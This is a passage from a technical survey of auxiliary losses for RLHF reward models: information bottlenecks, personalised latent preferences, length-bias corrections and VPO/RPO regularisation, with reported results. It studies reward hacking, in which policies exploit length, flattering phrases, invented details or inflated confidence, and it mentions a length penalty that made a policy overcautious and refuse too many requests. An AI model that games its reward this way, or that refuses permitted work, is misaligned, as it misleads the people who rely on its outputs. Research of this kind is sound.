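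The best strength for the bottleneck is less clear. The 2024 experiments tried β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and K at 32, 64 and 128. On harmlessness prompts, the policy did best with β = 0.1 and K = 128, the largest values tried. A stronger penalty might have worked even better, or might have started to remove useful features. K matters less than it may seem to, because an unused coordinate can stay at the standard normal and add nothing to the KL penalty. The experiments also left out β = 0, so they can't separate the effect of the KL term from the effects of the added noise and the extra layers.

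Both papers cite a theorem that bounds the error on new data in terms of I(X; S). As printed, the bound contains the square root of log I(X; S), which isn't a real number when I(X; S) is less than 1 nat. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this bound.

### A hidden variable for each person

InfoRM gives each output one distribution of scores, whoever is judging. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a hidden vector z to represent the person instead. Their method, VPL, needs no information about people beyond a few of their past choices. One network, the encoder, turns those choices into a Gaussian distribution over z. Another, the decoder, computes a score r(x, y, z) that depends on the person as well as the text. The loss for each person is

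−(average of log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))) + β · KL(q(z | the person's choices) ‖ N(0, I))

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected outputs.

The penalty pulls users' vectors towards the region where the prior has most of its mass. This matters because VPL trains its policy on values of z drawn from the prior, and would otherwise train on values that don't represent real users. The spread of q also measures the model's uncertainty about a user, and VPL can use it to choose the most informative questions. In a simulated navigation task, this reached the same performance with half as many questions.

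The Pets dataset shows the problem VPL addresses. All its simulated users like birds most and rabbits least, but some prefer dogs to cats and others cats to dogs. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 was right on 94.9% of all comparisons but only 63.3% of those between dogs and cats. VPL was right on 100% of both.

Poddar and colleagues also simulated users with UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately on several qualities. In UF-P-2, one type of user cares about helpfulness and the other about honesty, and the dataset keeps only pairs on which they disagree. VPL raised accuracy from 49.8% to 74.8%. In UF-P-4, which has four types of user, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.5%. When all users had the same preferences, VPL was about as accurate as the ordinary model, scoring 77.2% against 77.0%.

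However, these results provide little evidence about the KL penalty. Its weight was 0.0001 for Pets and zero for the UltraFeedback datasets. In the robot tasks, the weight cycled between 0 and 1 during training.

### Two groups who want opposite things

Suppose 80% of users want short answers and 20% want detailed ones. One comparison in ten pits a short answer against a detailed one, and each user always picks the preferred kind. On the other comparisons the groups don't differ, and the model is right 75% of the time. If the hidden vector identifies each user's group, the model can get every conflicting comparison right. If the vector carries no information, the best the model can do is predict the short answer with 80% probability for everyone:

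| | All comparisons | Conflicts, majority | Conflicts, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector identifies the group | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Vector carries no information | 75.5% | 100% | 0% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the model no longer distinguishes the minority from the majority. Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model predicts that 80% of people prefer the short answer, and 80% do. A policy trained on these scores would favour short answers for every user.

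A heavy enough penalty makes it optimal for the vector z to hold no information about a user's group. Suppose z holds I nats of this information. The group determines the choice on conflicting comparisons, so z can lower the average loss on them by at most I. If a share c of all comparisons are conflicting, z can lower the overall average loss by at most cI, while the KL term adds at least βI. When β is greater than c, storing any information about the group therefore raises the total loss. In the example, this happens at any β above 0.1.

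This limit depends on how often the groups disagree. The group sizes don't affect it, because a smaller group takes fewer nats to identify. The limit assumes that the code averages the preference loss over a person's comparisons, as VPL's formula does. If the code sums the losses over n comparisons instead, the limit is nc.

A light penalty can't supply information that the choices lack. If a new user provides eight random comparisons, the chance that none involves a conflict is 0.9⁸, or 43%. In that case, the model has to guess the user's group, and the majority is the better guess. For Pets, Poddar and colleagues avoided this by giving the encoder only comparisons between dogs and cats.

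### Posterior collapse

In practice, the hidden vector can lose its information even when the penalty is far too weak to make doing so optimal. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in other models with hidden variables. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identified it in VPL.

At the start of training, the encoder can't yet tell people apart, so z is mostly noise. The decoder also receives the full text, from which it can already predict the preferences that most people share. Training reduces the decoder's dependence on z because the noise only makes its scores less accurate.

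This leaves the encoder with almost no training signal from the preference loss, which reaches it only through z. If z hardly affects the scores, changing it hardly affects the loss. The KL term still applies, and it pulls the mean of every coordinate toward 0 and the standard deviation toward 1. Eventually every user gets the same standard normal distribution, the penalty is zero, and z is pure noise. Neither network can then improve the loss by changing on its own, because the decoder ignores z and z contains no information about the user for it to start using.

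Kim and Kim observed that during VPL's training, the encoder's means and spreads carried some signal at first, then drifted to the prior. Replacing a user's vector with random noise barely changed the predicted preferences.

They also reversed all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder gave both users the same distribution. In a successful run on Pets, the mean changed sign and the spread stayed the same.

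To measure collapse, they counted active units, the coordinates whose means vary noticeably between users. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with accuracy first and the share of active units second. SPL is Kim and Kim's own method:

| KL weight | UF-P-2, VPL | UF-P-2, SPL | UF-P-4, VPL | UF-P-4, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.5% / 0% | 63.6% / 92% | 57.3% / 0% | 61.9% / 94% |
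| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.7% / 91% | 63.7% / 97% | 57.1% / 0% | 62.2% / 96% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.5% / 91% | 63.4% / 90% | 57.2% / 0% | 62.5% / 86% |

On UF-P-2, VPL's accuracy was nearly the same whether it collapsed or not. It collapsed at the smallest penalty weight but not at the two larger ones, so reducing the weight doesn't reliably prevent collapse. All three weights are thousands of times below the limit of 0.1 in the two-group example. The optimiser may partly explain why VPL can collapse at such small weights. Adam, a common choice, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so once the preference loss stops producing a gradient through z, even a tiny KL gradient can cause full-sized updates to the encoder.

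The number of active units can show that the encoder distinguishes between users, but not that the decoder uses the difference. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 62.6% on UF-P-2, so VPL gained almost nothing from its vector, even though 91% of the coordinates were active. Replacing the vector with random noise and checking whether the predictions get worse tests both the encoder and the decoder.

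The ordinary model's 62.6% also differs from the 49.8% in Poddar and colleagues' experiments. A model with a single set of scores can't exceed 50% accuracy when two equally common types of user disagree on every pair. Kim and Kim's version of the data must therefore include pairs on which the types agree, or more users of one type, either of which leaves less room for a user vector to improve accuracy.

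### Preventing collapse

SPL, short for Swap-guided Preference Learning, builds the pattern from the successful Pets run into training. For every user, it also encodes the imaginary user with reversed choices, and adds the term

λ · [½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))]

Here μ is the mean vector, ℓ is the vector of log-variances, and the primes mark the imaginary user. The first part is 1 if reversing the choices leaves the mean unchanged, and 0 if it exactly reverses the mean. The second part keeps the two log-variance vectors pointing the same way.

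Because a cosine doesn't depend on vector length, small means satisfy this term as well as large ones. The KL penalty shrinks the means, so this term alone may not keep much information in z.

SPL also passes z through a series of adjustable transformations, so that its distribution can be more complicated than a Gaussian. Each one multiplies the vector by a scale and adds a shift. The shift depends on the part of the encoder's output that changes sign when the choices are reversed, and the scale depends on the part that stays the same. The decoder then uses z to rescale and shift its representation of the text, so that z can affect the score more for some users than for others.

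Kim and Kim tested the three components on UF-P-4:

| Components | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal term only | 57.2% | 0% |
| Rescaling in the decoder only | 57.0% | 0% |
| Transformations only | 59.1% | 11% |
| Transformations and reversal term | 62.1% | 94% |
| Transformations and rescaling | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

The transformations are essential, but they need one of the other two components to work well. When both other components are present, the reversal term adds only about 0.1 points. On a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, adding the reversal term to VPL prevented full collapse, with 46% of units active, but raised accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.6%.

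Rescaling matters more when the labels are unreliable. With 25% of the labels flipped, the smaller model scored 61.4% with all three components and 58.1% without rescaling. About 80% of its units stayed active in both cases, so an informative vector again didn't guarantee good predictions.

SPL's accuracy still depends on having enough choices from each person. With only two to four comparisons per user, it fell to 58.1% on UF-P-4, compared with 56.9% for both VPL and the ordinary model. All these language experiments use simulated users, each of whom judges responses by a single quality such as honesty. Real people's preferences probably overlap more, which would make a person's group harder to infer from a few choices. Kim and Kim's accuracy figures also combine all types of user, so SPL's gain of about 5 points on UF-P-4 could be spread evenly across them or come mostly from one or two.

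## Terms that remove dependence on length and other named features

Some auxiliary terms penalise the score only for depending on one feature that engineers distrust, usually length, whereas InfoRM limits all the information that reaches the score. Training with prior constraints also uses length, but only to set how far apart two scores should be.

In the datasets discussed below, people chose the longer response in between 58% and 66% of comparisons. A reward model can learn to favor length without learning anything about content, and adding words may then become the easiest way for a policy to raise its score. On the OpenAssistant dataset, where the figure is 66%, an ordinary reward model ranked 86.8% of pairs correctly when people had chosen the longer response, but only 39.3%, which is below chance, when they had chosen the shorter one.

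### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, or heads, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Each head multiplies the network's final hidden vector by its own weight vector, W_Q or W_L. The preference loss uses the sum of the two scores:

−log σ(r_Q(y⁺) + r_L(y⁺) − r_Q(y⁻) − r_L(y⁻))

This alone doesn't determine which head does what, so a second term assigns the roles:

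|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. The length head can then account for the tendency of longer responses to win, so the sum of the two scores can still fit the labels.

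A third term, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the two weight vectors toward being perpendicular, so that the heads use different directions of the hidden vector. Setting W_Q to zero would make this term zero and remove the quality head's correlation with length, so Chen and colleagues normalise both weight vectors to prevent this. They compute the length term once for the chosen responses and once for the rejected ones, and give every auxiliary term a weight of 1. After training, they discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

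Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves their correlation with length unchanged. Unlike a ridge penalty, the length term therefore gives the network no reason to shrink its scores. Chen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on about 22,000 comparisons, with these results on test data:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Kendall's τ with length | Accuracy when the longer response won | Accuracy when the shorter one won |
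|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 0.422 | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the perpendicularity term | 70.1% | −0.04 | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 69.2% | 0.008 | 82.4% | 45.4% |

To compare policies fairly, the researchers plotted each policy's score from a GPT-4 judge against its average response length. The best ODIN policies beat the best alternatives at every average length of 210 tokens or more, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The alternatives had a larger tuning budget, and they included policies trained with clipped rewards or an explicit length penalty. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

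### Correlation across prompts and within them

The last two columns of the table show that ODIN's quality head still tends to score longer responses higher. If the longer response won 66% of the test pairs, the head scored it higher in 0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6% ≈ 73% of them, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model and 50% for a score unrelated to length within each pair.

The explanation may lie in the constant C(x), which comparisons don't determine. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5, and another has responses of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0 and 1. The correlation between score and length over all four responses is zero, yet the longer response scores 1 point higher for both prompts. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering its scores for prompts that attract long answers, without changing any fitted preference.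 ODIN's separate terms for chosen and rejected responses have the same problem, because each group mixes responses to different prompts. Correlating the score gap with the difference in length would avoid this, since C(x) cancels in the gap.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for a correction applied after training, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length over all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general instructions. Within prompts, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, four of the five models favoured shorter responses to these prompts, while all five favoured longer ones on mathematics problems. One model's accuracy at picking the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem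 fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Another correction, which removes a length-related direction from the hidden vector, brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models on the general instructions.

### Fitting a curve of score against length

Pearson correlation also misses curved relationships. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, although length determines the score completely.

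Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, handle such curves in three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias. Next, a small network that sees only a response's length learns to produce a number f(length) that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. In the last stage, the reward model minimises

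−log σ(Δ) + |ρ(r, f(length))|

while the curve f stays fixed. The two networks take turns every eight steps, so the curve keeps following whatever bias remains. The correlation has a weight of 1, which the researchers did not tune.

The function of length that correlates best with the score is the average score at each length. So if the small network learns this function and the penalty reaches zero, the average score is the same at every length. In the experiments, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped.

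Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data, in which people chose the longer response 58% of the time. Each cell gives accuracy on pairs where the longer response won, then on pairs where the shorter one won:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5, 7B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% / 56.9% | 80.9% / 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% / 59.0% | 79.4% / 51.8% |
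| ODIN | 78.6% / 59.5% | 76.8% / 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% / 65.7% | 69.1% / 66.4% |

The fitted curve changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. By the same calculation as before, it reduced the share of pairs in which the longer response scored higher from about 65% to 57% for Qwen and from 69% to 54% for Gemma. With ODIN, the share was about 63% for both models.

The fitted curve also led to better policies. After DPO training on labels from each reward model, the Qwen policy's length-controlled win rate against its starting model was 58.6% with the ordinary reward model, 58.9% with ODIN and 62.2% with the fitted curve. Its responses averaged 757 characters with the fitted curve and 1,089 with the ordinary reward model. The paper gives no uncertainty for these figures, but the fitted curve had the highest length-controlled win rate with both language models, for both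 DPO and best-of-8 selection.

### Comparing whole distributions

Scores can depend on length even when their average is the same at every length. Suppose every short response scores 0, while half the long ones score 1 and the other half score −1. The average is 0 at both lengths, but a system that keeps the highest-scoring response will pick a long one whenever any of the long ones scores 1.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects such differences. Given two groups of scores, it looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between them, within a family of smooth functions. A kernel k, which measures how similar two scores are, defines the family and gives a formula for the squared discrepancy:

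MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are independent draws from the first group, and b and b′ from the second. With a Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the example gives 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 ≈ 0.35. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a score that would stay the same if only a response's length changed. They can't observe such altered responses, so they require the score to be statistically independent of length, which they acknowledge is necessary for their goal but doesn't guarantee it. To do this, they sort responses into bins by length, compute the discrepancy between every pair of bins, and add λ times the total to the preference loss. The same method works for any feature engineers can label.

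They tested two versions. The unconditional version compares bins across all responses, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected ones. Suppose chosen responses score 1 and rejected ones −1 whatever their length, and long responses win 66% of the time against short ones. Long responses then average 0.32 and short ones −0.32. Length didn't directly affect these scores, so the conditional version applies no penalty, but the unconditional version penalises the difference in averages.

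One experiment added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. After policy training with an ordinary reward model, 92.7% of test prompts produced the phrase in all 50 sampled responses. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the experiment measured reliance on the phrase but did not test whether the policy would endorse false claims.

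Neither the conditional nor the unconditional penalty was better in every comparison. In film reviews, the researchers linked positive labels to a topic such as music, then measured how accurately the policy judged sentiment. On reviews that mentioned the topic, accuracy averaged 74% with the ordinary reward model, 88% with the unconditional penalty and 58% with the conditional penalty. But the conditional penalty reduced dependence on the topic more than the unconditional one did. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy above 94%.

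*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the hidden vector into a part that should predict preferences and a part that shouldn't. It trains the second part adversarially to remove any information about the reward.

### What decorrelation costs

Removing a feature lowers the quality of the scores if people had good reason to care about it. Let Q be true quality and ℓ be length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. Then

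Q = ρℓ + √(1 − ρ²) · u

where u is the part of quality that is uncorrelated with length, also scaled to variance 1. Take any score s with variance 1 and no correlation with ℓ. Its correlation with Q is √(1 − ρ²) times its correlation with u, which can't exceed 1. The score's correlation with quality is therefore at most √(1 − ρ²).

For ρ = 0.5 this limit is 0.87, and for ρ = 0.2 it is 0.98. If score and quality are jointly Gaussian with correlation c, the score ranks two random responses correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(c)/π. A previously perfect score would thus rank 83% of pairs correctly after decorrelation at ρ = 0.5, and 94% at ρ = 0.2.

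Removing the length component can also produce a gain of equal size. Suppose annotators' judgments have a correlation of 0.5 with length only because long responses look impressive, and true quality is u, the part of the judgments unrelated to length. A model that reproduces the judgments perfectly then has a correlation of 0.87 with quality, and removing the length component raises it to 1. The annotators make exactly the same choices in both cases, so ordinary comparisons can show how strongly length predicts those choices, but no number of them can show whether the choices reflect useful detail or a bias.

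Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *RRM* that if quality and an irrelevant feature are perfectly correlated in the data, a model in which the feature influences choices fits exactly as well as one in which it doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues concede that the right correlation with length may not be zero, since people often value thorough explanations and some prompts ask for a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study by Bu and colleagues in which ODIN and a length-balanced dataset each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Bu and colleagues' alternative keeps ODIN's length head but gives it a weight that depends on the prompt. When a GPT-4o judge compared the resulting policy with one trained with an ordinary reward model, it preferred the former in 37% of comparisons and the latter in 28%.

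### Reward bias substitution

Even when length deserves no credit, penalising it may lead the policy to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They compare the optimal policies before and after a correction, and classify the result by the change in true reward and by whether any other irrelevant feature has shifted:

| Other irrelevant features | True reward rises | True reward stays level | True reward falls |
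|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Success | No effect | Overcorrection |
| Shifted | Contaminated success | Neutral substitution | Harmful substitution |

Removing a reward for length can change how much confidence a policy expresses, even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 1 point per unit of expressed confidence. In the reference model's outputs, both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is c. With β = 1, the optimal policy has an average confidence of 1 + c with the length reward and 1 without it. Removing the length reward therefore raises average confidence from 0.5 to 1 if shorter outputs tend to be more confident, with c = −0.5, but lowers it from 1.5 to 1 if c = 0.5.

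A fixed test set can't distinguish these cases, because the reward model and the test responses are the same in each. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four reference models for which the same correction produces success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, respectively. Every score computed on the test set is identical in the four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test response. Measuring true reward and the other features on the policies' own outputs distinguishes them.

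Their main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty acts during policy training and leaves the reward model itself unchanged, so this is indirect evidence about auxiliary terms. They used four random seeds for each λ:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
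| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted pressure from length to confidence. They reason that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident statements higher, so a length penalty removes hedges first. The penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned correct answers when a user objected.

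The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence of harm than of substitution. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points from λ = 0 to λ = 8, of which 15 came from falling accuracy and 4 from rising confidence. Classifying the result as substitution instead of overcorrection depends on that 4-point rise. The researchers didn't test directly whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence, and they used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

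Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit that found other exploitable features in the same reward model. The audit tested 17 attributes that might raise the model's score. The model gave higher scores for 10 of them even though a stronger language model judged them harmful, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. In an earlier length-penalty experiment, Miao and colleagues saw the policy become overcautious and refuse too many requests.

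Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for reward-model biases. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the reviewers' own tests. Another 12, including ODIN, the fitted curve and the MMD penalty, improved the policy by some measure, but their papers did not report enough about other features to rule out substitution. For the remaining 13, the papers did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on policy quality. No study measured the trained policy's confidence. The review shows that a near-zero length correlation is weak evidence of success, although missing measurements don't imply that these methods failed, and no list of features can be complete.

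### Changing the data instead

Liu and colleagues argue for changing the training data because engineers can't list every irrelevant feature in advance. Their method, RRM, adds comparisons that use responses written for other prompts. A response written for the given prompt is always labeled better than one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts are labeled a tie. Because a short answer to the right question is then preferred to a long, well-formatted answer to the wrong one, length and formatting become less useful for predicting the label.

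The method can create 14 new comparisons for every original one. Liu and colleagues kept those that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, which increased the dataset from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with a 14-point gain on difficult chat comparisons and a 4-point loss on reasoning.

They claim that the added data remove any causal effect of irrelevant features on the preference, but this doesn't follow for the most important comparisons, those between two relevant responses to the same prompt, because the new examples include none. A network could learn to check relevance first and still prefer the longer response when both are relevant.

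Counterfactual pairs change one feature of a response while keeping the rest as similar as possible. If people compare a concise answer with a padded version of the same content, their choices show whether they value extra length in itself. Such pairs can supply this information, which ordinary comparisons lack, provided the edits change only length and the labels come from careful judges.

Liu and colleagues compared RRM with ODIN by training policies with DPO:

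| Reward model | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

Both methods greatly improved on the ordinary model in the length-controlled comparison. RRM did better than ODIN on AlpacaEval and about as well on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Removing the ties from RRM's data made little difference. Its MT-Bench score was then 8.44 and its length-controlled win rate was 51.7%.

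Lamparth and colleagues summarise two further comparisons of ODIN with changes to the training data, and the results conflict. Kim and colleagues found that counterfactual pairs raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%, while their version of ODIN scored 12.2%. The model scored 17.0% before reinforcement learning, so their ODIN run may have failed. Bu and colleagues tested a simpler change to the data, balancing how often the longer response wins. The resulting policy won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%, whereas the ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%.

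How engineers change the data thus seems to matter more than whether they change the data or add an auxiliary term. Each comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival to ODIN, who had more reason to tune their own method than ODIN. Changing the data doesn't rule out substitution either. Srivastava and colleagues, who use a language model to generate counterfactual examples, are among the few who measured a side effect. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, while best-of-N selection with its reward model increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

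## Terms based on the policy a reward would produce

Some auxiliary terms depend on the policy that a candidate reward would produce. Unlike a length penalty, which helps only if engineers already know that length is the problem, these terms need no list of suspect features. If a reward wrongly gives some kind of output a very high score, the policy that maximizes that reward will appear to do extremely well. Penalizing the policy's score under that reward counteracts the error, whichever feature caused it.

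### The optimal value as an auxiliary term

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the objective used to train the policy. For a reward r, the best attainable result is

J*(r) = max over π of [average score under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

For a single prompt, this equals β log Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and the method averages it over prompts. The method, VPO, comes in two versions:

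- If engineers can collect new comparisons, it minimises −(sum of log σ(Δ)) − α · J*(r).
- If the data are fixed, it minimises −(sum of log σ(Δ)) + α · J*(r).

The first version is optimistic. When several rewards fit the labels about equally well, it favours one under which some policy would score very highly. The policy then produces outputs that this reward rates highly, and new comparisons test whether those ratings are right. The second version is pessimistic. With fixed data, no new comparisons can correct an overestimate, so it is safer to assume that untested outputs are poor. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used both principles, usually by computing a confidence interval for each reward. Such intervals are very hard to construct for large neural networks, and VPO doesn't need them.

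This form of the term fails, however, because J* rises and falls with the constant C(x), which comparisons don't determine. The optimistic version would therefore raise all the scores without limit, and the pessimistic version would lower them. Cen and colleagues prevent this by allowing only rewards whose average score under a calibration policy, π_cal, is zero. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gets the same effect by subtracting the average score under π_cal from J*. The result measures how much the best policy would improve on π_cal, after the KL penalty.

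Unlike an ideal centring term, this term also changes the gaps between scores. If π_r is the optimal policy for r, the derivative of the calibrated value with respect to the score of output y is π_r(y) − π_cal(y). The pessimistic version therefore lowers the scores of outputs that π_r produces more often than π_cal does, and raises the scores of those π_r produces less often. The optimistic version does the reverse.

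### A rarely compared output

Suppose A is a standard answer and B is an unusual one. People have compared them only twice, and each won once. Let β = 1, let the reference model produce both equally often, and let π_cal always produce A. A's score is then 0, B's score is Δ, and

J* = log(½ + ½e^Δ) = −log σ(−Δ) − log 2

Apart from the constant, this is the loss from one comparison that B lost. The pessimistic version therefore adds α invented losses to B's record, and the optimistic version removes α losses from it. If B won k of n comparisons, its fitted probability of winning is k/(n + α) under pessimism and k/(n − α) under optimism, as long as the second figure stays below 1. For α = 0.5:

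| B's record | No term | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The term has a large effect on the rarely compared output and almost none on the well-tested one. With these settings, the optimal policy produces B with exactly the probability in the table. The optimistic policy would therefore try B two thirds of the time, and the resulting comparisons would soon reduce the bias. With fixed data, the pessimistic bias remains because there are no new comparisons to reduce it.

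The last row shows that α is a crude substitute for a measure of uncertainty. At α = 0.5, the optimistic version does not encourage retrying an output that lost its only comparison, but at any α above 1 it would give that output an infinite score. The theory behind VPO avoids such extremes by assuming that the reward's parameters are bounded.

The term is designed to bias the figures in the last two columns so that the policy explores or acts cautiously. These figures are therefore not estimates of how often people would choose B. Engineers who also need accurate preference probabilities should fit a second model without the term.

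The direction of the bias depends on π_cal. In this two-output example, each output wins the pessimistic version's invented comparisons as often as π_cal produces it. If π_cal produced A and B equally often, the pessimistic version would add α/2 invented wins and α/2 invented losses. These are Glickman's pseudo-games, and they would leave an even record at 50%.

### What the theory guarantees

For the optimistic version, Cen and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total shortfall of the policies used over T rounds compared with the optimal policy. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of d known features. With high probability, the regret is then at most of the order of

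exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT)

ignoring logarithmic factors. C limits the size of the reward's parameters, and κ is the largest ratio of π_cal(y) to π_ref(y). The bound on the average shortfall per round falls as 1/√T, so running four times as many rounds halves it. Classical methods with explicit confidence intervals achieve the same rate. But the constant can be enormous. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e¹², or about 160,000.

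Chen and colleagues add that a fixed calibration policy can hinder exploration, because it determines which score differences the optimistic term emphasises. They describe a refinement in which Li and Yan use the current policy as π_cal in each round and draw the two responses from the current and previous policies. For a fixed list of options, the regret bound then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), without the exponential factor. At β = 1 this is T^(2/3), which grows faster than √T but has a much smaller constant factor when C/β is large.

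For the pessimistic version with α = √N, where N is the number of comparisons, the bound on the shortfall falls as 1/√N if the data cover the kinds of output that the optimal policy produces. VPO finds the policy that does best against the worst reward still reasonably consistent with the labels. An untested output may be bad under one of those rewards, so the policy tends to avoid it. This argument depends on convexity, which holds for linear rewards but generally not for deep networks.

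### From pessimism to imitation

The pessimistic term looks expensive, since J* involves a sum over every possible output. A short calculation turns it into a familiar loss. The formula for the optimal policy gives

r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

where Z is the sum Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and β log Z is the value before calibration. Averaging both sides over π_cal and rearranging gives the calibrated value:

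β log Z − (average of r under π_cal) = −β · (average of log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) under π_cal)

The reference model doesn't change during training, so penalising the value is the same as raising the log-probability that π_r gives to outputs from π_cal. This is the standard way to train a language model to imitate text, and the loss is often called the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reached this result at about the same time. They take the chosen responses in the dataset as π_cal and express the reward through its policy, as DPO does. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), minimises

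(DPO loss) + ηβ · (average of −log π(y⁺))

where η plays the role of α for an averaged preference loss. Other researchers had already combined an imitation loss with preference training, and this derivation gives a theoretical reason for doing so.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the only label prefers a to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c. A policy that produces a and c half the time each therefore minimises the loss, but its average true reward is 0.5, lower than the reference model's 0.675. Adding the imitation term favours probability on a, so the policy produces a every time.

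When π_cal consists of chosen responses, the invented comparisons in the earlier calculation would repeat the observed results for any pair of compared outputs, so the fitted probability would stay equal to the win rate. The term mainly pushes down outputs that nobody compared, such as c in the example, and would do so even if c were the best response of all. This is consistent with the theory of Liu and colleagues, which guarantees good performance only relative to policies that the data cover.

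Some bias appears between compared outputs when β is small, because the policy then favors the preferred output much more strongly than people do. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first output, the reference model produces both equally often, and β = 0.1. The fitted preference probability is 79.9% at η = 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues used, and would be 70% at η = 0.5. The weight used in practice therefore barely distorts well-measured preferences.

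### Results for VPO and RPO

Liu and colleagues trained two policies of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma:

| Measure | Mistral: DPO / RPO | Gemma: DPO / RPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 / 7.38 | 7.69 / 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 21.2% / 23.3% | 15.4% / 15.5% |
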